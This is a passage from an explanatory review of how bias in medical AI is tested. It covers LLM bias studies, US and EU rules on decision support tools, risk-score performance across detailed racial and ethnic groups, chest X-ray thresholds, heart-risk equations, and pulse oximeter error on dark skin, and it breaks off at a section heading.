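*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) covered more groups than most studies. Its 84 patient profiles combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and the seven broad categories of the 2024 OMB standard. For each profile, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote 500 medical questions without being given the profile, then answered them with the profile stated at the start. Kondrup and Imouza compared the 42,000 answers on length, readability and tone. On a scale where higher means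 easier to read, answers to intersex patients averaged −3.5, against 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. American Indian or Alaska Native patients got the least readable answers in all five medical areas. The largest gaps roughly doubled when the comparison combined sex with ethnicity.

With 14,000 answers for each sex, the readability gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear what it means for patients. The scale normally runs from 0 to 100, so all three groups got text the formula rates as close to unreadable. The matching school grades, 22.5 to 24.6, imply more than ten years of study after high school. The formula depends heavily on sentence length, and it may have counted long lists without full stops as single sentences. Kondrup and Imouza did not check whether the advice was correct, and they concede that their seven ethnic categories are too coarse for detailed analysis.

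Studies of sex bias have used only two categories. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, define sex as male or female and state that their definition leaves out gender identity, intersex variation and later changes to a person's recorded sex. They wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps, removed any mention of sex, and asked four models to guess it. GPT-4o mini guessed female in 70% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 36%. All four models labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female, but the vignettes covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one or two.

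Tsintsiper and colleagues then stated the patient's sex and asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses. The male and female lists contained different diagnoses for 58% to 78% of vignettes, depending on the model. These percentages probably include a good deal of random variation, which Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in repeated runs. Tsintsiper's team did not compare two sets of runs for the same sex, so this variation cannot be subtracted. The lists also overlapped less when the team increased the models' randomness, as expected if chance caused part of the difference.

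*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) varied the gender assigned to the model rather than comparing male and female patients. Six models answered 117 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a female persona, a male persona and one of unspecified gender. In more than 90% of cases, each model was either right under all three personas or wrong under all three. The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer under all three personas in only 59% of cases. These results are relevant to how a hospital should set up a chatbot, but they do not show whether women get worse answers than men.

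| Test | Patient characteristics compared | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| *DiversityMedQA* (2024) | Gender, ethnicity | Man or woman; a stated ethnicity |
| *EquityMedQA* (2024) | No fixed list | Raters judge each answer for bias |
| *HealthBench* (2025) | None | Scores by theme and by quality of answer |
| Kondrup and Imouza (2025) | Age, sex, race and ethnicity | 4 age groups; male, female, intersex; 7 OMB categories |
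| Liu and colleagues (2025) | None | The model's persona: female, male, unspecified |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues (2026) | Sex | Male, female |
| Young and Matthews (2026) | Race and ethnicity, sex | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian; man, woman |

Seven tests are too few to establish a trend, and other recent tests are broader. The 2026 triage audit that adds one phrase at a time includes phrases about insurance and interpreters. One set of exam questions varies sexual orientation and religion, and an emergency department study uses 32 profiles that include income, housing and gender identity. The CLINIC benchmark extends testing beyond the United States.

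### Whether race and gender can stand in for the rest

Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* against treating protected attributes as interchangeable, as a developer might by claiming that a system is fair in general because it passes fairness tests on race and gender. Papers on fair machine learning often define a protected attribute as "A (e.g., race or gender)" and then apply the same formula whatever A is. Wang's main example is a stereotype benchmark that was enlarged by applying every sentence to every group. "Women should not be in the STEM fields" became "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is roughly the opposite of the usual stereotype, so a model's response to it reveals little about prejudice against Asian people.

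Wang then describes how demographic attributes differ in ways that affect measurement. Some harms, such as misgendering a transgender person, have no counterpart for race. Researchers can estimate race from a surname and address, with known error rates, but they have no comparable way to estimate sexual orientation, and collecting it can endanger people in some countries. An auditor can reasonably count a multiracial patient in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary patient as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Technical fixes also do not transfer reliably between attributes. Wang cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling shifts between training and test data, which gave inconsistent results across attributes and datasets.

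In medicine, the correct answer can depend on a patient's characteristics. Testers who change "White" to "Black" in a counterfactual vignette usually assume that the treatment should stay the same. If they add "Jehovah's Witness" instead, a good answer about surgery should change, because most Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Counting that change as bias would penalise the better model.

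Wang argues that anyone who applies a method for one characteristic to another should justify doing so, though she does not claim that every characteristic needs its own method. She also raises most of the best objections to her own argument. People often measure disparities only when the method is easy to use, so a standard procedure for race and gender is better than an elaborate one that nobody runs. Once the procedure exists, adding a label for disability or transgender status can expose harms that developers had ignored. One characteristic is enough to show that a supposedly fair model discriminates. Choosing characteristics by context can also shorten the list. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, for example, she picks gender, race, age and learning ability, and considers sexual orientation and marital status not especially relevant.

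On this view, race and gender are a practical first screen, and US law protects people on both grounds. The screen works well for showing that a system is unfair, since one that misses more illness in Black patients has failed however it performs for other groups. How well it detects other problems depends on how unevenly they affect different races and genders.

Suppose a system detects 90% of sick patients who have insurance and 60% of those who do not. If 20% of sick patients are uninsured in every racial group, sensitivity is 84% in each group, and an audit by race finds no gap. If instead 10% of sick White patients and 30% of sick Black patients are uninsured, sensitivity is 87% for White patients and 81% for Black patients. The audit now finds a 6-point gap, though the gap by insurance is 30 points. If nothing else differs, the gap between two racial groups equals the gap by insurance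 multiplied by the difference in the share who are uninsured. An audit by race can therefore detect a small part of a gap by poverty in the United States, where race and poverty are linked, but almost none of a gap by sexual orientation, because gay and bisexual people are a minority in every racial group. A system that passes tests by race and gender cannot be claimed, on that basis, to be fair by orientation or religion.

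The defence is also stronger for audits of patient records than for vignettes. Hospital records may not list religion, and may cover too few patients to compare religious groups even if they did, whereas a researcher testing an LLM can simply add a religion to the vignette. Adding five religions to Kondrup and Imouza's 84 profiles would make 420 profiles and, at 500 questions each, 210,000 answers, which would take a small model a modest amount of computing. The larger problems are that the extra comparisons would produce more false alarms and that deciding when an answer ought to change requires medical judgement.

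### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the rule that implements it and added a provision on "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers both software and paper tools such as triage flowcharts. The provision names race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not religion, income, housing or insurance. HHS does accept complaints about religious discrimination in programmes that it runs or funds.

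Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of the six characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. They had to comply by 1 May 2025. The rule does not require them to calculate sensitivity for each group or to publish anything. A search for such tools would probably have missed the care-management software in the 2019 audit, because that software did not use race as an input, but the general ban on discriminating through a tool would still have applied.

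The meaning of "sex" has narrowed since 2024. McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* says the original rule's definition included pregnancy, sexual orientation, gender identity and sex characteristics. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck down the provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it cannot and will not enforce them. It will still enforce the protections for the other five characteristics and whatever the court left of the sex provisions. Its notice does not mention sexual orientation or sex characteristics, so both appear to survive. HHS will therefore not enforce this rule against a hospital because its system works badly for transgender patients.

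It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce the rest. In spring 2025, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cited changed policy priorities, deleted compliance resources and a reorganisation of the department as reasons for doubt. HHS made a further change in 2026 with a final rule on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines that rule. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

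An unequal error rate is evidence of unequal effects, but seldom of intent. Section 1557 takes its protections on race, colour and national origin from Title VI, so the change may make a bias test less useful to a patient who complains under either law.

### Disclosure rules for decision support software

Separate federal rules apply to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria in a rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, training data, validation and known risks.

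HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these attributes as the use of specific demographic data, data on social determinants of health (such as housing or income) and health status data. The demographic items in HTI-1 are race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and date of birth. This list is longer than Section 1557's and includes several characteristics that bias tests rarely cover. But developers only had to disclose this information, so a developer could comply by stating that a tool did not use sexual orientation, without checking how well it worked for gay patients.

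This requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when ONC's final rule, HTI-5, abolishes the 31 attributes for predictive tools and the developers' duty to manage those tools' risks. The rule, published on 28 October 2026, also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes ONC's original proposal from late 2025, which would have removed 34 criteria and dropped the model-card requirements.

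Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasons, which are that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the model cards. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that approve and buy software, which is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians ignored the cards. ONC's point about the FDA is also weaker than it sounds, because many decision support tools in health records fall outside FDA review. For those tools, Section 1557 is the only federal protection left, and it does not require developers to tell hospitals which groups their tests covered.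 Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though small rural hospitals may lack the bargaining power that large academic ones probably have.

### Voluntary guidance and European law

Were, Li and colleagues (2025) offer voluntary guidance on race alone in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, with "points to consider" at each stage of building a model. The paper is a perspective article by 12 authors, so it carries less authority than a formal consensus statement. They advise developers to ask what race represents in a model, not to use it as a proxy for genetics, and to check whether a category means the same thing in another country or decade. They also suggest asking whether data on income, language or education could replace race or add to it. In one model they cite, predictions of hospital deaths among Black patients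 improved when the developers added such data. But they warn that simply deleting race can do more harm, because it may be the only information in the data about something that affects patients' health.

The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), came from a formal consensus process. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations. Under these, the people who compile a dataset should document which groups it contains, how they obtained the labels and who may be missing, and developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in the setting where the system will be used. The recommendations include no universal list of groups, which fits Wang's argument. But this lets a developer choose a convenient set, and a hospital comparing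 two products may find that their developers tested different groups.

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation protects privacy by restricting the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. A developer therefore needs a legal basis to use data on religion to test whether a system works as well for Muslim patients as for others. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 provides one by letting providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, use special-category data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, are not enough. Providers must limit access to the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

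The Act also requires these providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, but it does not list the groups to compare. Age, sex and income are not special categories of personal data, so developers can use them to test for bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

| Rule or guidance | Characteristics named | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
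|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557, decision tools | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Bans discrimination; requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks | In force, without gender identity |
| HTI-1 disclosure | Race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, social determinants, health status | Requires developers to disclose whether a tool uses them | Ends for predictive tools on 28 December 2026 |
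| Were and colleagues | Race | Offers points to consider | Voluntary |
| STANDING Together | No fixed list | Asks developers to choose groups by context | Voluntary |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Special categories, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation | Permits their use to detect bias | No list of groups to test |

Income and housing get the least coverage in US rules. Of the federal rules discussed here, only HTI-1 covered them, and from 28 December vendors of predictive tools will no longer have to tell hospitals whether their tools use this information.

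## Emergency department risk scores across 26 racial and ethnic groups

Race is one of the two characteristics that bias tests cover most, but nearly all of those tests use only broad categories. Finding disparities within those categories requires patients who have both a broad label and a detailed one. For *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) found enough such patients in the emergency records of one Boston hospital. Their models are old and simple, but an auditor could repeat the design on any newer system.

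### The patients, the scores and the test

The data cover about 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. When they registered, patients could choose a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The team sorted most of the visits into four broad categories and split these into 26 detailed groups. Four of the 26 groups contain the patients who chose only a broad label.

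| Broad category | Visits | Named detailed groups (patients) | Visits with only the broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 244,093 | Russian (2,041), Brazilian (820), Eastern European (611), Portuguese (586), other European (4,221) | 92% |
| Black | 92,168 | Cape Verdean (2,677), African (2,349), Caribbean (1,574) | 83% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 35,205 | Puerto Rican (4,169), Dominican (3,060), Guatemalan (991) and seven more, down to Cuban (250) | 9% |
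| Asian | 18,321 | Chinese (4,027), Indian (859), Southeast Asian (828), Korean (500) | 39% |

The scores had to predict three outcomes. About 45% of visits led to hospital admission. About 6% had a "critical" outcome, meaning the patient died in the hospital or moved to intensive care within 12 hours. About 3% led to a return within 72 hours of discharge.

Two of the five scores were existing bedside tools, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART), which add up points for vital signs and age. The team trained the other three, one for each outcome, with logistic regression, a method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the weights. The 64 facts included age, sex, vital signs, past illnesses and the urgency rating from 1 to 5 that a nurse assigns on arrival, but not race. A more complex method, XGBoost, predicted no better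 and ranked the groups in much the same order.

For each group, the team calculated AUROC, AUPRC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the score misses, or 100% minus sensitivity), then compared each detailed group with its whole broad category. Three outcomes, four metrics and 26 groups make 312 comparisons, so at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 16 false findings. The team therefore multiplied every p-value by 312 (the Bonferroni correction), and a difference counted as significant only if its original p-value was below about 0.00016.

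### Differences inside the broad categories

Three outcomes and four broad categories give 12 combinations. For each metric, the table shows how many of these combinations had at least one detailed group that differed significantly from its category.

| Metric | Trained models | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| AUPRC | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| False negative rate | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
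| AUROC | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Brazilian patients, whom the dataset counts as White, had a lower AUPRC than White patients overall for all three outcomes. In the Asian category, Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often the outliers. For predicting admission, the single AUPRC for "Hispanic or Latino" patients overstated the model's performance for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients and understated it for Salvadoran patients.

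In their best-known result, Movva and colleagues found more variation within the four broad categories than between them for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and in some cases more than twice as much. They measured variation between categories, which an ordinary audit can detect, as the standard deviation of each metric across the four categories. For variation within categories, they took the standard deviation across the detailed groups in each category and averaged the four results.

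### Three reasons why the scores differ

For admission and critical outcomes, the team found no significant link between a group's size and the model's performance on it, although a model might learn less about groups with few patients. They then measured three other differences between groups.

Diagnoses differed among the detailed groups. Hypothyroidism was about three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and a diagnosis of alcohol abuse was 3.5 times as common among Korean patients. One form of heart failure was nine times as common among Russian patients as among other White patients. These comparisons do not adjust for age, which may explain part of the gap for Russian patients, because glaucoma and several other diagnoses common in that group are typical of old age. Black patients who named a detailed group had fewer chronic illnesses than those who chose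 only "Black". The team suggests this is because many of the patients who named a group are immigrants, who tend to be healthier than Black people born in the United States.

Outcome rates also differed between groups. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients overall, and the Korean and Southeast Asian groups also had unusual outcome rates. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate varied with the outcome rate (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88), but AUROC did not.

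Finally, the same facts about a patient could mean a different risk depending on the patient's detailed group. For each broad category and outcome, the team fitted one regression that gave every detailed group its own baseline risk, and another that also gave every group its own weight for each fact. The second fitted significantly better in 11 of 12 cases. For critical outcomes, the weight of the nurse's urgency rating varied between detailed groups in three of the four broad categories.

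This last test is less reliable than the other two. Korean patients made 774 visits, and at the overall rate about 46 of these would have ended in intensive care or death. Fitting up to 64 separate weights to so few events will pick up a lot of noise, which can look like a real difference between groups. The team was surprised to find more varying weights in the three smaller categories than among White patients, but overfitting could produce that pattern.

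The remedy depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues show that if groups differ only in their symptoms, a model that estimates risk correctly doesn't need group membership as an input, although its sensitivity and false positive rate will still differ between groups. If the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups, a model that ignores group will be wrong on average for some of them, and adding the detailed group to the model may help. But Movva and colleagues point out that raising or lowering the estimated risk of everyone in a group by the same amount would not change that group's AUROC or AUPRC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

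### How much of the result is about the scores

Movva and colleagues put AUPRC first among their metrics, but it is the hardest to interpret because it tends to be higher where the outcome is more common. Brazilian patients are admitted less often, so their low AUPRC is expected and doesn't by itself show that the score ranks them badly. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* advises against using AUPRC at all where fairness between groups matters.

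Differences in false positive and false negative rates also don't establish that a model under-predicts a group's risk. A healthier group will have lower scores even if every score is correct, so fewer of its members will cross a fixed threshold, which can raise the false negative rate and lower the false positive rate. The team found this pattern for Brazilian patients and concluded that the model under-predicted their risk. The team also checked calibration, which would show whether the scores were too low, and found that in 8 of 12 combinations at least one detailed group had a calibration error significantly different from its category's.

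The study's measure of calibration error, though, is biased upwards in small groups. It divides patients into ten bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute gap between predicted and actual rates, so chance errors don't cancel out. Each test set has about 540 Korean visits, or about 54 per bin. With so few visits per bin, a perfectly calibrated admission score would appear to be off by roughly four percentage points, compared with the model's measured error of 2.5 points over all patients.

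Small groups also inflate the variation within categories, because a figure based on few patients varies more by chance. To check for this, the team cut the broad categories to about 15% of their size, to match the average detailed group, and the result held. But two very large groups, the White and the Black patients who gave only the broad label, raise that average to about 15,000 visits, while 13 of the 26 groups had fewer than 1,600. Even the Asian category kept about 2,800 visits after the cut, so the broad figures were still steadier than most of the detailed ones.

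The p-values for the trained models are also too small. The team measured uncertainty by splitting the data at random 1,000 times, training on 30% of patients and testing on the other 70%, so any two test sets share most of their patients. For a simple rate, the spread across such splits is only about two-thirds of the real sampling error. A difference that just passed the corrected threshold would have an accurate p-value of about 0.01 before correction, which is weak evidence among 312 comparisons. For NEWS, which needs no training, the team used the bootstrap, which is more suitable because it redraws a full-size dataset. The team still found differences in the false positive rate in almost every combination, but differences in AUROC in only two, both among White patients.

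The comparison also gives every group equal weight, so fewer than 600 Portuguese patients count as much as 117,000 White patients with no detailed label. It therefore measures how much groups differ. An auditor would have to weight the groups by size to find out how many patients the broad figure misdescribes.

### Who is in the 26 groups

Only a small minority of White and Black patients are in the detailed groups. A patient who chose only "Black" may not have known that a narrower answer was possible, or may have found none that fit. The three named Black groups are Cape Verdean, African and Caribbean, and an American whose ancestors were enslaved usually can't name the country they came from. Within the Black category, the study therefore probably compares recent immigrants and their children with everyone else.

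The labels also mix countries with regions. "Colombian" appears beside "South American" and "Guatemalan" beside "Central American", so a Colombian patient could reasonably choose either of two groups. "Southeast Asian" combines Filipino and Vietnamese patients, although the 2024 OMB standard lists them separately. The most striking variation among White patients depends on how Brazilian patients are classified. Movva and colleagues followed census practice in counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, and they acknowledge that others dispute this. Moving the Brazilian patients to the Hispanic category would have changed both kinds of variation without changing the scores.

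Admission has a different problem as a measure of illness, because it depends on doctors' decisions. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used data from the same hospital to estimate that doctors admitted Asian patients at a 0.8% risk of death, and Black and White patients at a 0.3% risk. The hospital admitted 39% of both Asian and Black patients, although mortality was 0.7% among the Asian patients and 0.4% among the Black patients. If these estimates are right, some Asian patients counted as false alarms for an admission score were ill enough that doctors would have admitted a White patient with the same risk. The 2019 audit found the same weakness in health care costs. Death is a better measure of illness, but it is much rarer.

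The broad categories are still inadequate. Groups within one category clearly differ in illness and outcome rates, so scores with one fixed threshold produce different error rates for them. It is uncertain how often the scores rank patients less well in one detailed group than in another.

### A shared threshold in 117 chest X-ray models

The same split between error rates and ranking appears in medical imaging. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models on chest X-rays, one for each pairing of nine image-processing networks with 13 findings such as pneumonia and fracture. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive images in a validation sample. The study compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients at two hospitals, including Beth Israel Deaconess.

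AUROC did not differ significantly by race in any model at either hospital, but the false positive rate did in 107 of the 117 models at the Boston hospital and in 54 at the other. In the median Boston model, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false positives per 100 clear X-rays than the group with the lowest. The median gap at the second hospital was 6.

A developer who reported only AUROC could thus state that none of the 117 models showed a significant race gap at either hospital, even though most of the Boston models had a gap in false positives. AUROC depends only on the order of scores within a group. If a model scores everyone in one group slightly lower, the order stays the same but fewer people cross the threshold, whether they are ill or not.

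Among Boston patients under 40, the median model caught 70% of the findings in White patients and raised false alarms on 28% of their clear X-rays. For Hispanic patients, it caught 50% and raised false alarms on 13%. If the scores follow bell curves, both pairs of figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79. Judged only by false positive rates, the model would seem to work better for Hispanic patients, even though it missed half of their findings.

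AUROC helps a developer judge whether the model can tell sick from healthy patients in each group, and so whether it needs better training. In deployment, a threshold determines each patient's result, so a claim that the system treats groups alike needs both sensitivity and the false positive rate at that threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a significant difference between groups does not identify its cause or prove that a model is unfair.

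The team found no significant AUROC gap, but their test could have missed moderate differences in ranking. In the median Boston model, the observed gap was 0.060, and a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models. When the team added enough noise to one group's scores to create a gap of about 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time. The test did find significant AUROC differences between age bands in 64 models.

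Combining the X-ray datasets from the two hospitals created gaps that neither hospital had on its own, and 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC on the combined data. All of the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from the other hospital, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals.

Counting images instead of patients also made the test unreliable. When the team shuffled race labels at random, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that treated every image as independent still showed a "significant" gap in false positives 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that resampled whole patients. Emergency data carry the same risk because Puerto Rican patients in the Boston records averaged more than three visits each.

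Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each race did not shrink the gap in false positives. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals examine the threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test new thresholds. A separate threshold for each race would make race an input to the tool, and Section 1557 requires US hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input. The problem of broad categories would also return, because one threshold for all Asian patients would fall between the best thresholds for Chinese and Korean patients.

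### Heart-risk equations in detailed groups

Some later researchers have adopted detailed groups. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports them for 4,579 patients in a heart-ultrasound dataset. That dataset comes from the MIMIC collection, like the emergency records, but it has no diagnostic labels for testing a model. The admission-threshold study cites Movva and colleagues but uses only four broad categories, and it leaves out Native American patients because there were too few.

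The best new evidence comes from two California studies of PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023 to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke without using race. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) covered 361,778 Sutter Health patients in the north of the state. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 542,848 Kaiser Permanente members in the south.

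Their published figures allow the same comparison as in the Boston study. The table gives standard deviations for the basic equation's predictions of total cardiovascular disease. The C statistic is a version of AUROC for events that happen over time, and the two calibration measures compare predicted with actual events.

| Health system and measure | Across broad categories | Across seven Asian groups | Across three Hispanic groups |
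|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter, C statistic | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Sutter, calibration slope | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Kaiser, C statistic | 0.008 | 0.022 | not studied |
| Kaiser, predicted/actual events | 0.19 | 0.13 | not studied |

In three of the four rows, the broad categories differ from one another more than the detailed groups within them do. The exception is the C statistic at Kaiser, where random error of the size implied by the study's confidence intervals would produce about half of the variance among Asian groups. The studies cover different categories (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian at Sutter, and White, Asian and Pacific Islander at Kaiser), and neither divides White or Black patients into detailed groups. Still, they suggest that the Boston result is not a general rule.

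The detailed figures still matter for treatment. At Kaiser, the basic equation predicted 18% more events than occurred among Asian patients overall, 4% more among Southeast Asian patients other than Vietnamese, and 39% more among Korean patients. If it predicts an average risk of 10% for a group of Korean patients, about 7% will have an event, so doctors may offer drugs to people who gain little from them. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, it predicted 14% fewer events than occurred. A combined "Asian or Pacific Islander" category, as in the 1977 standard, would have mixed an overestimate with an underestimate.

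Yan and colleagues call the differences in performance small, while Au and colleagues ask for risk models tailored to each population. Their numbers are similar, and much of their disagreement is over how large an error is worth correcting. The pattern across groups also differed between health systems. Filipino patients had close to the predicted number of events at Kaiser, but at Sutter the equation clearly overestimated their risk. The largest overestimate was for Chinese patients at Sutter and for Korean patients at Kaiser. A hospital can't safely rely on another hospital's results to judge how a score works for its own Korean or Filipino patients, and about a quarter of Kaiser's Asian patients had no detailed group recorded.

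## Skin colour in pulse oximeters and skin-disease classifiers

The detailed groups in the Boston and California studies still sort patients by ancestry. But some medical devices shine light through the skin or photograph its surface, so their accuracy can vary with how much light the skin absorbs. This may differ widely between two people who tick the same race or ethnicity box. The OMB standard has no field for skin colour, and hospitals rarely measure it, so researchers testing whether a device worked on dark skin have often compared Black patients with White patients, using race as a proxy for colour.

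### From light to an oxygen reading

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on the finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Doctors can measure saturation accurately by taking blood from an artery, but that hurts and takes time. The clip gives a reading within seconds.

A pulse oximeter clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much of each gets through. Haemoglobin absorbs more red light when it isn't carrying oxygen and more infrared when it is. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the finger, so the absorption of both wavelengths rises and falls with the pulse. For each wavelength, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins contribute mainly to the steady part, so this should cancel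 them out. The device then divides the red result by the infrared result and uses a calibration curve to convert this ratio to a saturation. Manufacturers build the curve by lowering the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers and comparing the ratio with the saturation measured in blood samples. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25 × ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 gives 97.5% and a ratio of 1 gives 85%.

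Skin pigment affects the reading, although in theory it should make no difference because it does not pulse. One explanation is that the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, not exactly 660 nanometres. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this light less strongly, so the ratio comes out too low and the reading too high. For example, if the ratio should be 1 but comes out at 0.94, the textbook formula gives 86.5% instead of 85%. If this explanation is right, the error should grow as oxygen falls, because the blood then contains more haemoglobin without oxygen.

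Calibration is a second source of error. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, point out that manufacturers can lower a volunteer's oxygen only to a certain level and usually extrapolate the calibration curve below it. This can cause errors at low saturations, especially in highly pigmented skin. Researchers documented disagreements between oximeters and blood tests soon after the devices appeared in the 1980s, but according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, nobody has fully understood or corrected the problem.

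Many AI systems use pulse oximeter readings as an input and inherit their errors. NEWS, one of the bedside scores in the Boston study, adds three points for a reading of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. If a patient's blood is at 91% and the oximeter shows 94%, the score is two points too low. A bias test that treats the recorded saturation as correct would not detect this error.

### Missed low oxygen by recorded race

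Michael Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in December 2020 with *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. One dataset covered 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who were receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020. The other covered 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In Michigan, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients. In the larger dataset, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

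*Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (VUMC News, 2022) describes a study of 1,024 patients on ventilators. When oximeters read 92% to 96%, low oxygen was three times as common in Black patients. A systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, covered 18 studies of past records. Seventeen linked oximeter errors to patients' self-reported ethnicity, and the other had only 194 patients.

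But Sjoding's team divided the missed cases by all readings in the reassuring range, so their rate depends on how many patients in each group have low oxygen as well as on the device. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of low-oxygen cases in everyone and never raises a false alarm. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 50 have low oxygen, it misses 10, which is 1.0% of the 960 people with normal readings. In a group of 1,000 of whom 150 have low oxygen, it misses 30, or 3.4% of 880. The rates differ more than threefold although the device performs identically in both groups. The false negative rate is a better measure because it is calculated only from patients whose oxygen is low.

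Hospital records also have a timing problem. A patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes, especially if a nurse turns up the supply after a low reading. *Skin Pigmentation and Pulse Oximeter Accuracy in the Intensive Care Unit* cites critics who doubt that paired readings taken that far apart describe the same state of the body.

Neither objection justifies dismissing the 17 studies, but none of them can show that pigment caused the gap, because they grouped people by ethnicity. Even some laboratory work relied on race. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* compared only Black and White volunteers, to maximise the contrast in skin pigmentation, and recommended that later studies measure pigmentation objectively.

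### The Fitzpatrick types, the Monk scale and the individual typology angle

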